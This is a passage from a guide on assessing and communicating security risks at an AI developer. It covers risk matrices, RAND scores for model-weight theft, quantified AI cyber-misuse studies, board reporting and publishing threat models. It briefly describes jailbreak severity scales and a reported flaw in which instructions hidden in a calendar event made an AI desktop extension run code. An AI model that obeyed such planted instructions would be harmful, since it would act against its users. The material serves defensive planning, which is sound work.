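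The state-backed insider (B) now has a lower priority than the tampering (C), although B's expected loss is more than two and a half times as large. The matrix rates A and C equally, and B and D equally. It puts only two of the six pairs in the right order, A above D and C above D. The result is also fragile, since raising B's probability from 4% to 5% would turn B yellow.

Cox found that when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than picking at random. Security threats often follow that pattern, as in the example, where the most likely threat costs the least and the least likely costs the most.

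Experts disagree about whether to keep using matrices. Cox recommends caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating. Krisper (2021) discusses 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and argues for avoiding matrices altogether. In a comment on the blog post, a practitioner from a crewed spaceflight programme defends a version in which engineers define every level of each axis in specific technical terms. Such definitions reduce disagreement over what "high" means, but they don't change the geometry of the matrix. A matrix may be good enough for setting aside trivial threats, but it is unreliable for choosing among serious ones, which is what people setting a budget have to do.

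### RAND's feasibility scores

Another common method is to have experts score each threat. Scores look more precise than colours but can be just as arbitrary. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), which draws on the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, describes a team that rates financial, technical and organisational risk from 1 to 5 and weights them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The team may have chosen those weights only because the project's sponsor is the finance chief.

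RAND's scores for attacks on model weights are better founded, because RAND told its experts exactly what to estimate. Each score, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), roughly represents the likelihood that the most capable actor in a given attacker tier could carry out a given attack in one operation. The target is an average technology company with only ordinary security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it takes further attacks to reach them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to accept the cost and risk.

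RAND collected the scores in several rounds, in which experts gave initial estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores, and finally discussed them at in-person workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so the published scores are a judgement of where opinion centred, not an average. RAND overruled experts only where evidence contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

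A developer can use RAND's scores to decide which attacks to defend against. Eight attack vectors score 1 for the three lower tiers of attacker and more than 1 for at least one of the two state tiers, so they matter only to a developer that is defending against states. But the scores aren't yearly probabilities, and a score of 4 doesn't mean twice the likelihood of a 2. A developer with better security than the average company RAND assumed should also expect attackers to succeed less often.

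The number of attempts also matters, because each score describes a single operation. If attackers make n independent attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five attempts with a 2% chance each give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, about the 10% in the example for threat A.

RAND's account of where its experts disagreed can help in deciding how wide a range to put around an estimate. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence operations and access to isolated networks. Most agreed that the threat from attacks specific to AI is unknown.

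RAND also warns against judging an attack's feasibility by what it would cost to mount from scratch. A state that has already built its tools and infrastructure pays far less for each new operation, so estimates based on the full cost understate how common state attacks are.

### Ranges and simulation

Giving a range instead of a single number shows how unsure the estimator is. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is the best-known method for cyber risk that works with ranges. It splits risk into how often a loss occurs and how large it is. The frequency depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed, and the size includes immediate costs, such as repairs, and later ones, such as lawsuits. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), FAIR expresses the result in money, such as millions of dollars of expected loss per year, so that managers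 can treat it like any other business risk.

Splitting an estimate into parts makes it easier to question. For example, the 2% chance per attempt for threat A could come from the four-step attack path in the sample entry on stolen credentials. If the steps have a 50%, 40%, 50% and 20% chance of working, each given that the earlier steps worked, multiplying the four gives 2%.

Errors in the estimates for each step compound. If the true probability of each of the four steps is one and a half times the estimate, an attempt succeeds about 10% of the time, and five attempts a year give a 41% chance of theft instead of 10%. An analyst who presents only the original 10% annual estimate hides how much it depends on four guesses.

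FAIR handles this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives a range for each factor, and a computer draws a value from every range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The output shows how often each level of loss came up.

The next table gives a range of probabilities for each of the four invented threats. It holds the losses fixed to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, although a real analysis would use ranges for them too. Each threat's original probability is now its most likely value. The mean comes from a standard formula for such ranges, which adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides the sum by six.

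| Threat | Range of yearly probability | Expected annual loss at the low end | At the most likely value | At the high end | At the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% to 15% | $20 million | $40 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| B | 1% to 10% | $10 million | $40 million | $100 million | $45 million |
| C | 1% to 15% | $3 million | $15 million | $45 million | $18 million |
| D | 20% to 40% | $4 million | $6 million | $8 million | $6 million |

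The ranking of the threats depends on which column is used. At the low end, A has the largest expected loss, and the customer data leak (D) ranks above the tampering (C). At the high end, B's expected loss is much larger than A's, and C's is close to A's. B's mean is slightly higher than A's because B's range extends further upward than downward. In random draws from these ranges, B has the larger expected loss about 58% of the time, which is only weak evidence that B is worse.

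The developer could reasonably keep $40 million as the working figure for both and record the ranges beside it. The ranges also show where better information would help most. A security agency's briefing on state recruitment of AI staff might raise or lower B's estimate several-fold, while learning more about D could change its estimate only a little.

Even a reliable ranking is not enough to decide how to spend a budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) argues that funding measures from the top of a priority list until the money runs out can fail to make the best use of the budget when the measures' benefits are correlated.

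### Quantified AI risk scenarios

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar methods to AI. The most detailed attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and estimates how much AI increases the expected annual damage. The victims are mostly businesses and infrastructure rather than AI developers, but a developer can use the same method for attacks on itself.

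Each of the nine models multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers took the steps of each attack from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without AI, then asked how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task in a hacking benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, recommends expert estimates because historical data are scarce.

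The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. A language model supplied most of the estimates, and in these two scenarios it often gave a narrower, more symmetric uncertainty range than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average, so the narrower ranges explain part of the apparent fall in risk. A human estimator who trims a worst case because it seems embarrassing would introduce the same error.

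The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and newer systems have surpassed the AI capabilities those numbers reflect. A developer can still use the study's structure, which lets critics identify which number they dispute.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked factors in which the probability of each depends on the factors that lead to it. For example, the chance that a thief copies the model weights out of a developer's systems could depend on whether the thief has an administrator's account. A network needs no record of past catastrophes, so it suits attacks that have never happened. But without such a record, its probability ranges represent structured expert judgement rather than measured frequencies, and they can be no better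 than that judgement.

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, models built on past data soon become obsolete, partly because attackers adapt to new defences. Estimates, like controls, therefore need a review date.

### How accurate experts are on rare attacks

Nobody has measured how accurately experts estimate the risk of model weight theft, because there are too few known cases to check against. Expert estimates are an established method in other fields, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses them to assess power plants. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that their proper use and limits for advanced AI remain underexplored, particularly for improbable, severe events.

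Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to estimate one ransomware scenario. For each item, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lay between the two limits. Earlier research had found that letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces bias. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and revised their estimates individually.

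The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew they were outliers. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, and the average correlation between distance from the group and width of range was 0.38. This check only compares experts with the group, so it would not reveal an error the whole group shared.

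Calibration training is meant to correct overconfidence. Trainees answer questions with known answers by giving ranges they are 90% sure contain the truth, then count how often they were right. Someone whose ranges contain the truth only half the time learns to widen them. This can teach people to express their uncertainty, but it cannot teach them about secret attacks. It is also hard to tell whether the skill carries over to estimating threats, because if B's 4% is correct, the developer would wait 25 years on average for a single case. The developer could instead test its estimators on frequent events, such as how many employees will open a simulated phishing email next month, and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

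Pooling several estimates cancels errors in different directions, but it doesn't correct for something all the experts overlook. The result also depends on the pooling method. Suppose three experts put threat B at 2% and a fourth, who used to work in counterintelligence, puts it at 10%. The average is 4%, for an expected annual loss of $40 million, while the median is 2%, for a loss of $20 million. Neither figure shows that one expert sees a much greater danger. Murray and colleagues kept such disagreements visible by drawing each simulated case from one randomly chosen expert's ranges, so that the results include the outlier's view. The developer should also ask the fourth expert to explain the higher estimate before settling on a number, since the reason may be something the others don't know.

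Language models make estimating faster. Each human expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, which took weeks or months. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. For the scenario as a whole, humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell which was right. A newer model might do better, but developers should compare its estimates with those of their own experts before relying on it.

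Even if a developer cannot test its estimates for accuracy, it can test them for consistency. Shostack + Friends Blog suggests checking whether different people rate the same threat alike and whether one person gives the same rating later. If one team puts threat C at 1% and another puts it at 15%, the developer should resolve that difference before debating how to rank A and B.

### Severity scales that companies share

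Companies may be reluctant to exchange estimates in dollars because these reveal a lot about their business. A common severity scale lets them compare problems without sharing those estimates. Security teams already use one for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a scale for jailbreaks that defeat an AI model's cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens it to CVSS.

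The forum's scale has four factors, according to Kumari's *Business Standard* article *Explained*. Two measure severity by considering what restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks and how broad or powerful that capability is. The other two measure the likelihood of use by considering how easily someone can put the jailbreak into practice and how easily others can find it. Developers can use the combined rating to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The forum calls version 1.0 an initial release and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026, so a developer should record which version it used for each rating.

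In an earlier draft scale by Anthropic, assessors rate a jailbreak by scoring four similar factors and adding the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors may raise the final level if the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

The levels are meant to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. If each step means five times the danger, one problem at level 3 is worse than four at level 2, so a team that counts closed cases or averages the levels will prioritize the wrong work.

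Ratings on Anthropic's scale also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. The finding would have been severe then but would rate 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A developer comparing old and new ratings therefore needs to know what tools attackers had at each date.

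These scales rate misuse of a model, but the four threats in the example are losses to the developer. The scales also don't include a yearly frequency or a sum of money. A high rating means the developer should fix the jailbreak quickly, but to compare that fix with a control against weight theft, the developer still has to estimate how often attackers would use the jailbreak and how much damage they would do.

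## Giving engineers, executives and the board the same picture

The invented developer now has estimates for its four threats and must present them to its engineers, executives and board. If each group writes its own account of the threats, the accounts will soon disagree. It is safer to keep one source document and use it to produce a register for engineers, a one-page summary for executives and a paper for the board.

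### Three documents from one source

| | Engineer's register | Executive summary | Board paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every threat to the team's systems | The few threats that need a decision now | The largest possible losses, and any threat whose estimate has changed a lot |
| Keeps | Attack paths, controls and their last test, tasks, deadlines, assumptions | Likelihood and loss as ranges, cost and inconvenience of each proposed control, risk owner, residual risk | Residual risk that executives propose to carry, harm to the public, overdue work, main uncertainties |
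| Drops | Loss calculations, apart from a line on why each task matters | Attack paths, log searches, product names | Individual tasks and most individual controls |
| Presenter | The person who maintains the controls, at the team's planning meeting | The security chief, with the owner of each risk | The chief executive, with the security chief there to answer questions |

For threat A, the theft of model weights with staff credentials, the three versions might read as follows.

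| Document | Wording for threat A |
|---|---|
| Engineer's register | A stolen session token and a service account with excessive rights give read access to the weights. Build two-person approval for every export. Keep the 50-gigabyte copy alert running. |
| Executive summary | Criminals have a 5% to 15% chance each year of stealing our strongest model, at a loss of about $400 million. Approve two engineers for three months and a delay of about an hour for each export. |
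| Board paper | Management asks the board to accept a 5% to 15% yearly chance of a $400 million loss until a new control is working. The figure excludes harm to the public. |

Each version should include the number of the source entry and the date of the estimate, so that anyone can trace a figure in the board paper back to its entry. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) reports interviews from 2021 with 18 executives, directors, security chiefs and consultants at large UK organisations. One executive described a similar system at their firm, where reports passed through four levels of committee and lost detail on the way. The board's figures were still always a subset of those the security chief used to run the department, not "a parallel universe of metrics".

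Entries on insider threats need more care. The general register should not describe how the company monitors staff for signs of bribery, because that information would be most useful to an engineer who has taken a bribe.

Companies disagree about who should present to the board. Most of the security chiefs in the UK study reported to the head of IT, and the researchers suspect that many never address the full board, only a committee. One security chief prepared material for the finance chief, who translated it well for the directors but had to bring their questions back afterwards. An executive who also chaired boards wanted to hear about security from the chief executive, and saw a problem if the chief executive couldn't answer questions. Having the chief executive present is sensible for an AI developer, because losing a model would hurt the whole company. The security chief should still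 attend, since anyone who relays a warning may soften it.

Boards have little time for security updates. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* reports that a typical slot is about 30 minutes and that at 35% of boards only a committee hears the update. One director in the UK study wanted a chart that would take two minutes and end with a budget to endorse. Another interviewee met the chair of the audit committee before every board meeting to go through the detail and plan how to raise the important issues, and a security chief who needs a longer discussion can prepare in the same way.

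### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

The most direct evidence that threat modelling can change what an organisation does comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught a threat modelling method to 25 of the Command's 67 staff in 2017 and examined the effects over 120 days. Eighteen participants were technicians, and the rest worked in leadership, compliance or support. None had used such a method before, and the Command had relied mainly on commercial security products that met city and industry guidelines.

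Each participant's training consisted of a one-hour class, which included exercises on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an imaginary online shop, and a one-hour individual session on their own job. The method, Center of Gravity, comes from 19th-century military strategy. Participants state the organisation's goal, list the assets that support it, and pick the one that all the others depend on.

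They then separate what this central asset does from what it uses. A system that monitors staff computers, for instance, spots intruders (what it does) over a network connection (what it uses). For each thing the asset uses, participants ask what would make it fail and who or what could take advantage, from a foreign state to a badly trained employee. Finally, they draw up a defence plan.

Participants took 37 minutes on average to get from the goal to a plan, and together they proposed 147 mitigations. They judged that 33% were new, 31% would improve existing measures and 36% were already sufficiently in place. The paper's introduction describes 64% as new, but that figure includes the improvements.

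Two senior leaders reviewed the plans without knowing who had written them. They thought 24 of the 25 would address the threats, although they rated eight of those only "somewhat likely" to do so. They judged 16 detailed enough to carry out. One plan that fell short listed three items, including "Better change control", without explaining how to achieve it. The researchers had included a fake entry as a check, and the leaders caught it, so they were not approving everything they saw.

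The participants' jobs affected what they saw as central. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a technical tool, such as a firewall or a server, while four of the six support staff in the comparison chose something non-technical, such as relationships, funding or policies. Four participants realised that the organisation relied too heavily on personal relationships and needed written agreements. A source document written only by technicians could easily miss that weakness.

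After 30 days, 20 participants said they used ideas from the method in their daily work, and 21 said they had carried out at least one of their own mitigations. Their confidence in their ability to mitigate threats was 26% higher than before the training. Of the five who hadn't adopted the method, four said they were too busy with urgent tasks.

### How the findings reached New York's leaders

A week after their individual sessions, six participants turned a wall of the main meeting room into an "urgent priorities" board. It listed the work needed on the weaknesses they had found and divided that work into two-week periods. Leaders later moved the list into project management software, used it to follow progress, and introduced "demo days" on which staff showed that their defences worked. Five of the 25 participants held leadership roles, so some of the organisation's leaders had done the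 analysis themselves.

The organisation soon put staff time and equipment into the new plans. It adopted eight new categories of controls, including monthly reviews of who could access what and a second person's approval for changes to access rules. Stevens and colleagues measured the results of three controls.

| Control | Scale | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring | 1,331 sensors within 30 days of the training | Staff detected and handled 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical and 135 of high severity |
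| Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password | 80 accounts in one part of the network | The extra step blocked the hijacking of five privileged accounts |
| Bug bounty, which invites outsiders to find and report flaws | A 24-hour trial with 17 security researchers | The researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server, and the city fixed them |

The study had no control group, so it cannot show what would have happened in the city without the training. The 541 attempts are the least informative result, because new sensors in unwatched parts of a network will detect something regardless of why they were installed. The engineer in charge of the sensors believed that every attempt could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but that is one person's judgement.

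The five blocked hijackings are better evidence. The attackers failed at the multi-factor step, which suggests they already had the passwords. But multi-factor login was standard advice in 2017, and the city might have adopted it anyway. The city also merged its older cybersecurity division into Cyber Command midway through the study, and a reorganisation can free up money and attention by itself.

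The results may also apply less well elsewhere because the participants were volunteers from a single organisation and leaders rated their own staff's plans. An AI developer's staff might find fewer easy improvements if their employer already uses multi-factor login everywhere.

The study provides less evidence about communication. Participants reported that they could explain the importance of threats to leaders better than before, and Stevens and colleagues saw this reflected in how quickly the organisation acted. They did not measure what the leaders understood before or after, or test whether circulating a document would have worked without the training, the conversations and the wall. They suggest further research on training executives alongside staff. For now, their results give more support to analysing threats as a group than to sending out a report.

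### How findings get lost before they reach managers

In many organisations, threat modeling findings stay with the team that produced them. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Managers rarely attended the sessions and usually saw only the results, which they could not always interpret without the context. The development team was mostly responsible for follow-up, which depended on its product owner's priorities.

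Most of these practitioners actively promoted threat modelling, so organisations with less enthusiastic staff may do worse. Even these supporters found its value hard to prove, and one called it "an article of faith". They had some successes, though. One threat model written during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack, and some practitioners shared such stories with managers to win support.

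Inviting executives to part of a session could help them interpret the results. The Dutch practitioners thought managers would contribute useful knowledge, but said managers feared a highly technical discussion or had no time. A developer could invite executives for half an hour to discuss how a theft or an outage would affect the business, and leave the attack paths for later.

Notes from a session also need editing before anyone can summarise them. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, asked 12 security experts to each analyse two of three imaginary medical devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The experts moved freely between threats and remedies, and often named a remedy without the threat behind it. For example, all 12 proposed limits on what users may do, but only five mentioned the threat of someone gaining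 rights they shouldn't have. An executive who read such notes would see a list of proposed spending without the reasons for it, so whoever maintains the source document has to add the missing threats.

None of the 12 checked the finished analysis for gaps. They had about half an hour per device and no employer's process to follow, so they may be more thorough at work. Still, a developer should not assume that experienced staff will do this check without being asked.

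Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it’s very technical*, interviewed 25 developers of open-source software, almost all of whom considered threats as they came up instead of following a set process. They recorded each threat separately, for instance as an item in an issue tracker, so nobody could see the threats to the whole system. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps only a task list can tell executives how many security tasks remain open, but not easily which ones protect the weights.

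### What boards do with security reports

Boards may receive a good report and still make little use of it. Most participants in the UK study said that setting the budget was the only security decision their boards made. One security chief said the board always asked whether it was providing enough money. Another had to explain that the department needed less money and more questioning from the board. Opdenbusch and colleagues argue that boards should also decide concrete questions, such as how long an outage the company could tolerate or which countries it may store data in.

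Some directors stayed quiet because they were afraid of showing how little they knew about technology, which left security chiefs to decide what the board heard. The 18 interviewees were found through professional contacts, partly with help from the UK's cybersecurity agency, and may be more interested in security than their peers.

*Inexpert Supervision* (2025), based on interviews with 20 directors and 18 security executives and consultants, found that directors without security expertise could go through the same steps as expert directors, but their oversight was mostly symbolic. They often asked questions such as "How are we doing?", or asked whether an attack in the news could happen to their company. They also worried less than the experts did that security chiefs might filter reports, though security chiefs themselves widely regarded filtering as an important issue.

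A clearer board paper cannot replace a director who knows what to ask. In the UK study, one director's questions about security led management to send more technical people to board meetings. Interviewees disagreed about whether to appoint a specialist to the board, partly because the other directors might leave the subject to that person.

A 2026 survey by the research firm IANS and two partners found that directors were least satisfied with the forward-looking part of the reports they receive. 82% were satisfied with reporting on regulation, but only 47% with reporting on the impact of evolving threats. The sample was 17 directors, according to SecurityBrief US's *CISOs brief boards often but lack strategic influence* (2026), so those percentages represent 14 and 8 people. The survey's larger sample of security chiefs points to a similar weakness, since 95% brief their boards regularly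 but only 10% influence financial decisions.

Changing threats matter especially to an AI developer because each new model may be more attractive to thieves than the last. The developer's board paper could open with the estimates that have changed since the previous meeting and the events that would change them again, such as the release of a stronger model.

### Jargon and false agreement

When nobody in a meeting asks a question, or people ask only about the size of the budget, jargon may be the cause. Teaching the vocabulary only partly helps. In New York, 30 days after the course, just 13 of the 25 participants could correctly identify a "critical capability", one of the method's basic terms. It works better to describe the loss in ordinary words and then ask a director to explain the threat back. If the director can't say what the company would lose and what management wants to do about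 it, the paper needs rewriting.

Directors still need some background. Opdenbusch and colleagues recommend short, regular training, and warn against leaving it to security chiefs alone, because the board is supposed to oversee their work.

People can seem to agree without understanding each other, even when everyone speaks plainly. Seven participants in the UK study used the term "risk appetite", meaning the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take, but none explained how a board decides on it. One expert told Thompson and colleagues that safety and security groups at medical device companies had processes that met at fixed points, but the groups didn't necessarily understand each other. The expert called this "pretty dangerous".

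False agreement usually becomes apparent after the meeting, when people who approved the same paper make incompatible decisions. At the invented developer, for example, the board might accept "a low risk of theft" while the head of research takes this as permission to skip two-person approval before a deadline. The chair can catch the misunderstanding earlier by asking each person to write down separately what the decision allows and forbids. Concrete questions also help. One UK executive framed risk appetite by asking whether the company would pay a ransom, and whether it should hold Bitcoin in case it had to.

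### Good news only, and threats without an owner

Some reports show only progress, such as completed tasks, rising scores and blocked attacks. Their writers may have good reason to leave out problems. In *The CISO Report 2025*, a survey by the software company Splunk, 21% of security chiefs said someone had pressured them not to report a compliance problem. Opdenbusch and colleagues quote a security chief from earlier research who got nothing by asking leaders for time, but found that showing them phishing test results worked.

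A report is probably incomplete if it shows no residual risk, no overdue work and no estimates that have risen for several meetings in a row. Counts of blocked attacks deserve particular suspicion. If New York's count of 541 had doubled in the next period, the cause could have been better detection, more attackers or more sensors.

The simplest correction is to include a fixed section in every board paper on what has got worse and what the security team does not know. Outside testers can also report directly to a board committee. The committee should choose testers who have nothing else to sell. Some UK executives distrusted the large audit firms, and the researchers note that these firms may also be trying to sell the board consulting work.

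Threats can also go unrecorded, and so never reach a report, because whoever records one may have to fix it. One Dutch practitioner considered it more dangerous for teams to assume that another team would act than for their diagrams to be inconsistent. All 12 medical device experts passed some of the risk elsewhere, such as to the hospital or the patient's phone. That can be legitimate, but only if whoever takes on the risk knows about it and can manage it.

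An AI developer is most likely to omit threats from its register when no department clearly owns them. Research, legal and security staff might each expect one of the others to deal with what researchers reveal at conferences. The security team can find such gaps by comparing its register with RAND's nine categories of attack and asking about any category with few or no entries. A script that rejects entries without an owner is otherwise a useful check, but it can make the problem worse, because someone who cannot find an owner may give up on the entry. The script should instead assign the entry to the security chief, who has two weeks to find an owner. If none is found by then, the chief executive names one.

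## Preparing a version that outsiders can read

The register, the executive summary and the board paper all stay inside the company, so a customer deciding whether to trust an AI developer with its data usually has to rely on contract clauses or the developer's answers to a questionnaire. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack propose that companies edit and publish their existing threat models.

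### The case for public threat models

A public threat model lets customers compare their own security concerns with the threats a product's designers considered. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two infusion pumps. One sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud, while the other can store them on the hospital's servers. A diagram in each threat model would show the difference before the hospital began negotiating. After the purchase, the hospital's engineers could see which attacks the pump resists and which they have to stop themselves.

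Publication might also save developers and their customers some paperwork. Many large customers send each supplier their own security questionnaire, and in Kohnfelder and Shostack's experience neither side is happy with the result. In a letter to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the Threat Modeling Manifesto group (2023) shared their hope that publication could replace an "avalanche" of questionnaires. Neither source gives figures. Customers would probably still ask about matters outside a product's design, such as how the supplier vets its staff, so publication is more likely to shorten questionnaires than to eliminate them.

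Customers also need to know which problems a developer doesn't intend to fix. Shostack's *Publish your threat model!* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in the macOS version of Cursor, an AI coding tool. The developers replied that it fell outside their threat model. Without a published threat model, customers couldn't tell whether that was a considered decision or an excuse made up afterwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic gave the security company LayerX the same reason for not fixing a flaw that let instructions in a calendar event run code on the user's computer. Such limits may be reasonable, but customers should be able to read about them before they install the software.

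All this is based on open design, an old principle of computer security that says security should never depend on hiding the design. The principle still allows for secrets. Banknote printers, for example, keep some anti-forgery details to themselves, but everyone knows such details exist. Specialist paper makers also sell each currency's paper to only a few customers, so a forger who knew everything about the paper would still struggle to get any.

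The evidence for these benefits is thin. Kohnfelder and Shostack did not conduct a formal survey. They list 12 precedents, one of which Shostack helped to write, and report that publication improved the debate in each case. For instance, when Apple and Google published the risks of their COVID exposure notifications, they answered critics who had been objecting to imagined designs. These improvements are plausible, but nobody measured them, and the paper leaves the effects and costs of publication to future research.

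### Editing the entry on stolen staff credentials

The sample entry on stolen staff credentials, threat A, shows how to edit for outsiders. Following the procedure in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, the security team first collects the entry and everything it depends on, such as the data flow diagram, the access rules and the loss estimate. It then adjusts the level of detail. Outsiders should learn that an attacker could take over a researcher's account, but they don't need the four steps that lead from an infected file to the weights.

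Next, the team removes material meant only for colleagues, such as links to tasks, staff names and the request for two engineers. It also redacts secrets, including the alert limit, because a thief who knew it could stay just below it, and the loss estimate, because rivals would learn from it how much the model is worth to the company.

These cuts leave gaps, so the team has to restore some context. The developer's engineers know that the research cluster and the public service are separate systems, but a customer doesn't, and will want to know whether the entry concerns customer data.

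The team then reads the draft as an attacker would. The internal entry mentions a service account with excessive rights, and deleting that mention would not make the account any safer. Removing the extra rights may take only a few days, so the team should do it before publishing. Two-person approval will take three months to put in place, and until then the team has to disclose in the public entry that some risk remains, without explaining how to exploit it.

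| Field | Internal entry | Public entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft of model weights from the research cluster through stolen staff credentials | Theft of model weights through stolen staff credentials |
| Asset | Final weights of our strongest model, 2 terabytes, on the cluster's storage servers | The weights of our strongest model. The systems that hold them contain no customer data. |
| Harm | The thief could run the model without our safeguards or monitoring, and we could not recall the copy. | Unchanged |
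| Adversary | OC3, a criminal group or industrial spies, with no help from an insider | Criminal groups and industrial spies. A separate entry covers insiders. |
| Attack path | Infected file, stolen session token, service account with excessive rights, slow copying | An attacker takes over a researcher's account and uses it to copy the weights. |
| Controls in place | Phishing-resistant login; 25 people with read access; an alert above 50 gigabytes a day | Phishing-resistant login for all staff; access only for those who need it; monitoring for unusual copying |
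| Planned control | Two-person approval for every export | We are adding a further control on exports. |
| Residual risk | A stolen session token gets past the login check. A thief under the alert limit needs about 40 days. | An attacker who takes over a session after login may get past the login check. |
| Likelihood and loss | 5% to 15% a year; about $400 million | Removed |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure; head of the identity team | An address for questions and reports of flaws |
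| Assumptions | No copies on laptops. The thief needs all 2 terabytes. Our list of service accounts is complete. | Our rules forbid copies of the weights outside these systems. |
| Review | 1 March 2027, or after a relevant change | Last reviewed in December 2026; next review by March 2027 |
| Technical records | Links to diagrams, log searches and tasks | Removed |

The assumptions need the most care, because an attacker who reads them will look for ways to make them false. If the document says "Our list of service accounts is complete," an attacker is likely to search for an account the team forgot. The team should check the list again before deleting that line from the outside version.

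Before publication, a few customers can read the draft and point out passages that only insiders would understand. Executives and lawyers may then have to approve it. The risk owner should approve it too, since a lawyer is unlikely to notice that a control described in the draft no longer works.

The team also plans updates. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest revising a public threat model after a design change, an incident, or an attack on another company that might also work against the developer. They also list commercial reasons, such as losing a sale over security or finding that customers keep misreading the same passage. If each public entry includes the number of its internal source entry, a script can flag the public entry whenever the internal one changes.

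### What a gap tells the reader

An editor can leave out threats that the developer has already dealt with, descriptions of defences, or threats that nobody has solved, and each omission has different consequences.

| What the editor leaves out | Danger to the developer | What an outsider may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A solved threat | Damage to its reputation, but no new weakness | The developer overlooked the threat. |
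| The details of a mitigation, with the threat still named | Little, if the defence works | The developer knows about the threat, but nobody outside can judge the defence. |
| An unsolved threat | The weakness is still there for an attacker to find | The developer overlooked the threat, so it may be worth trying. |

When a threat model leaves out a threat, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has solved it. An attacker can compare the document with a general list, such as RAND's 38 attack vectors, and start with whatever is missing. A customer can do the same and conclude that the developer was careless. Kohnfelder and Shostack therefore advise strongly against cutting solved threats to save space. They make an exception for threats that a redesign has eliminated, such as attacks on a network connection that the product no longer has.

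Hiding a mitigation is safer than hiding a threat. The developer can write that a trade secret defends against a named threat, and customers can decide whether that is enough. If the developer did this for every entry, though, customers would simply have to trust it.

Unsolved threats are the hardest to handle, and it is best to solve them before publishing. If that isn't possible, the developer can describe the remaining risk in general terms, as the public entry does with stolen sessions. It can also state that the document is incomplete and name an outside assessor who has read the full version. Attackers will already assume that gaps exist, and these disclosures don't show them where to look.

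Even supporters of openness disagree about how much to include. The Threat Modeling Manifesto group debated whether companies should reveal the full threat model, only the risks they had addressed, or only those they had not. Customers most need to know about the unaddressed risks so they can protect themselves, but attackers would also most like to read about those risks.

### Meta's threat model for WhatsApp Private Processing

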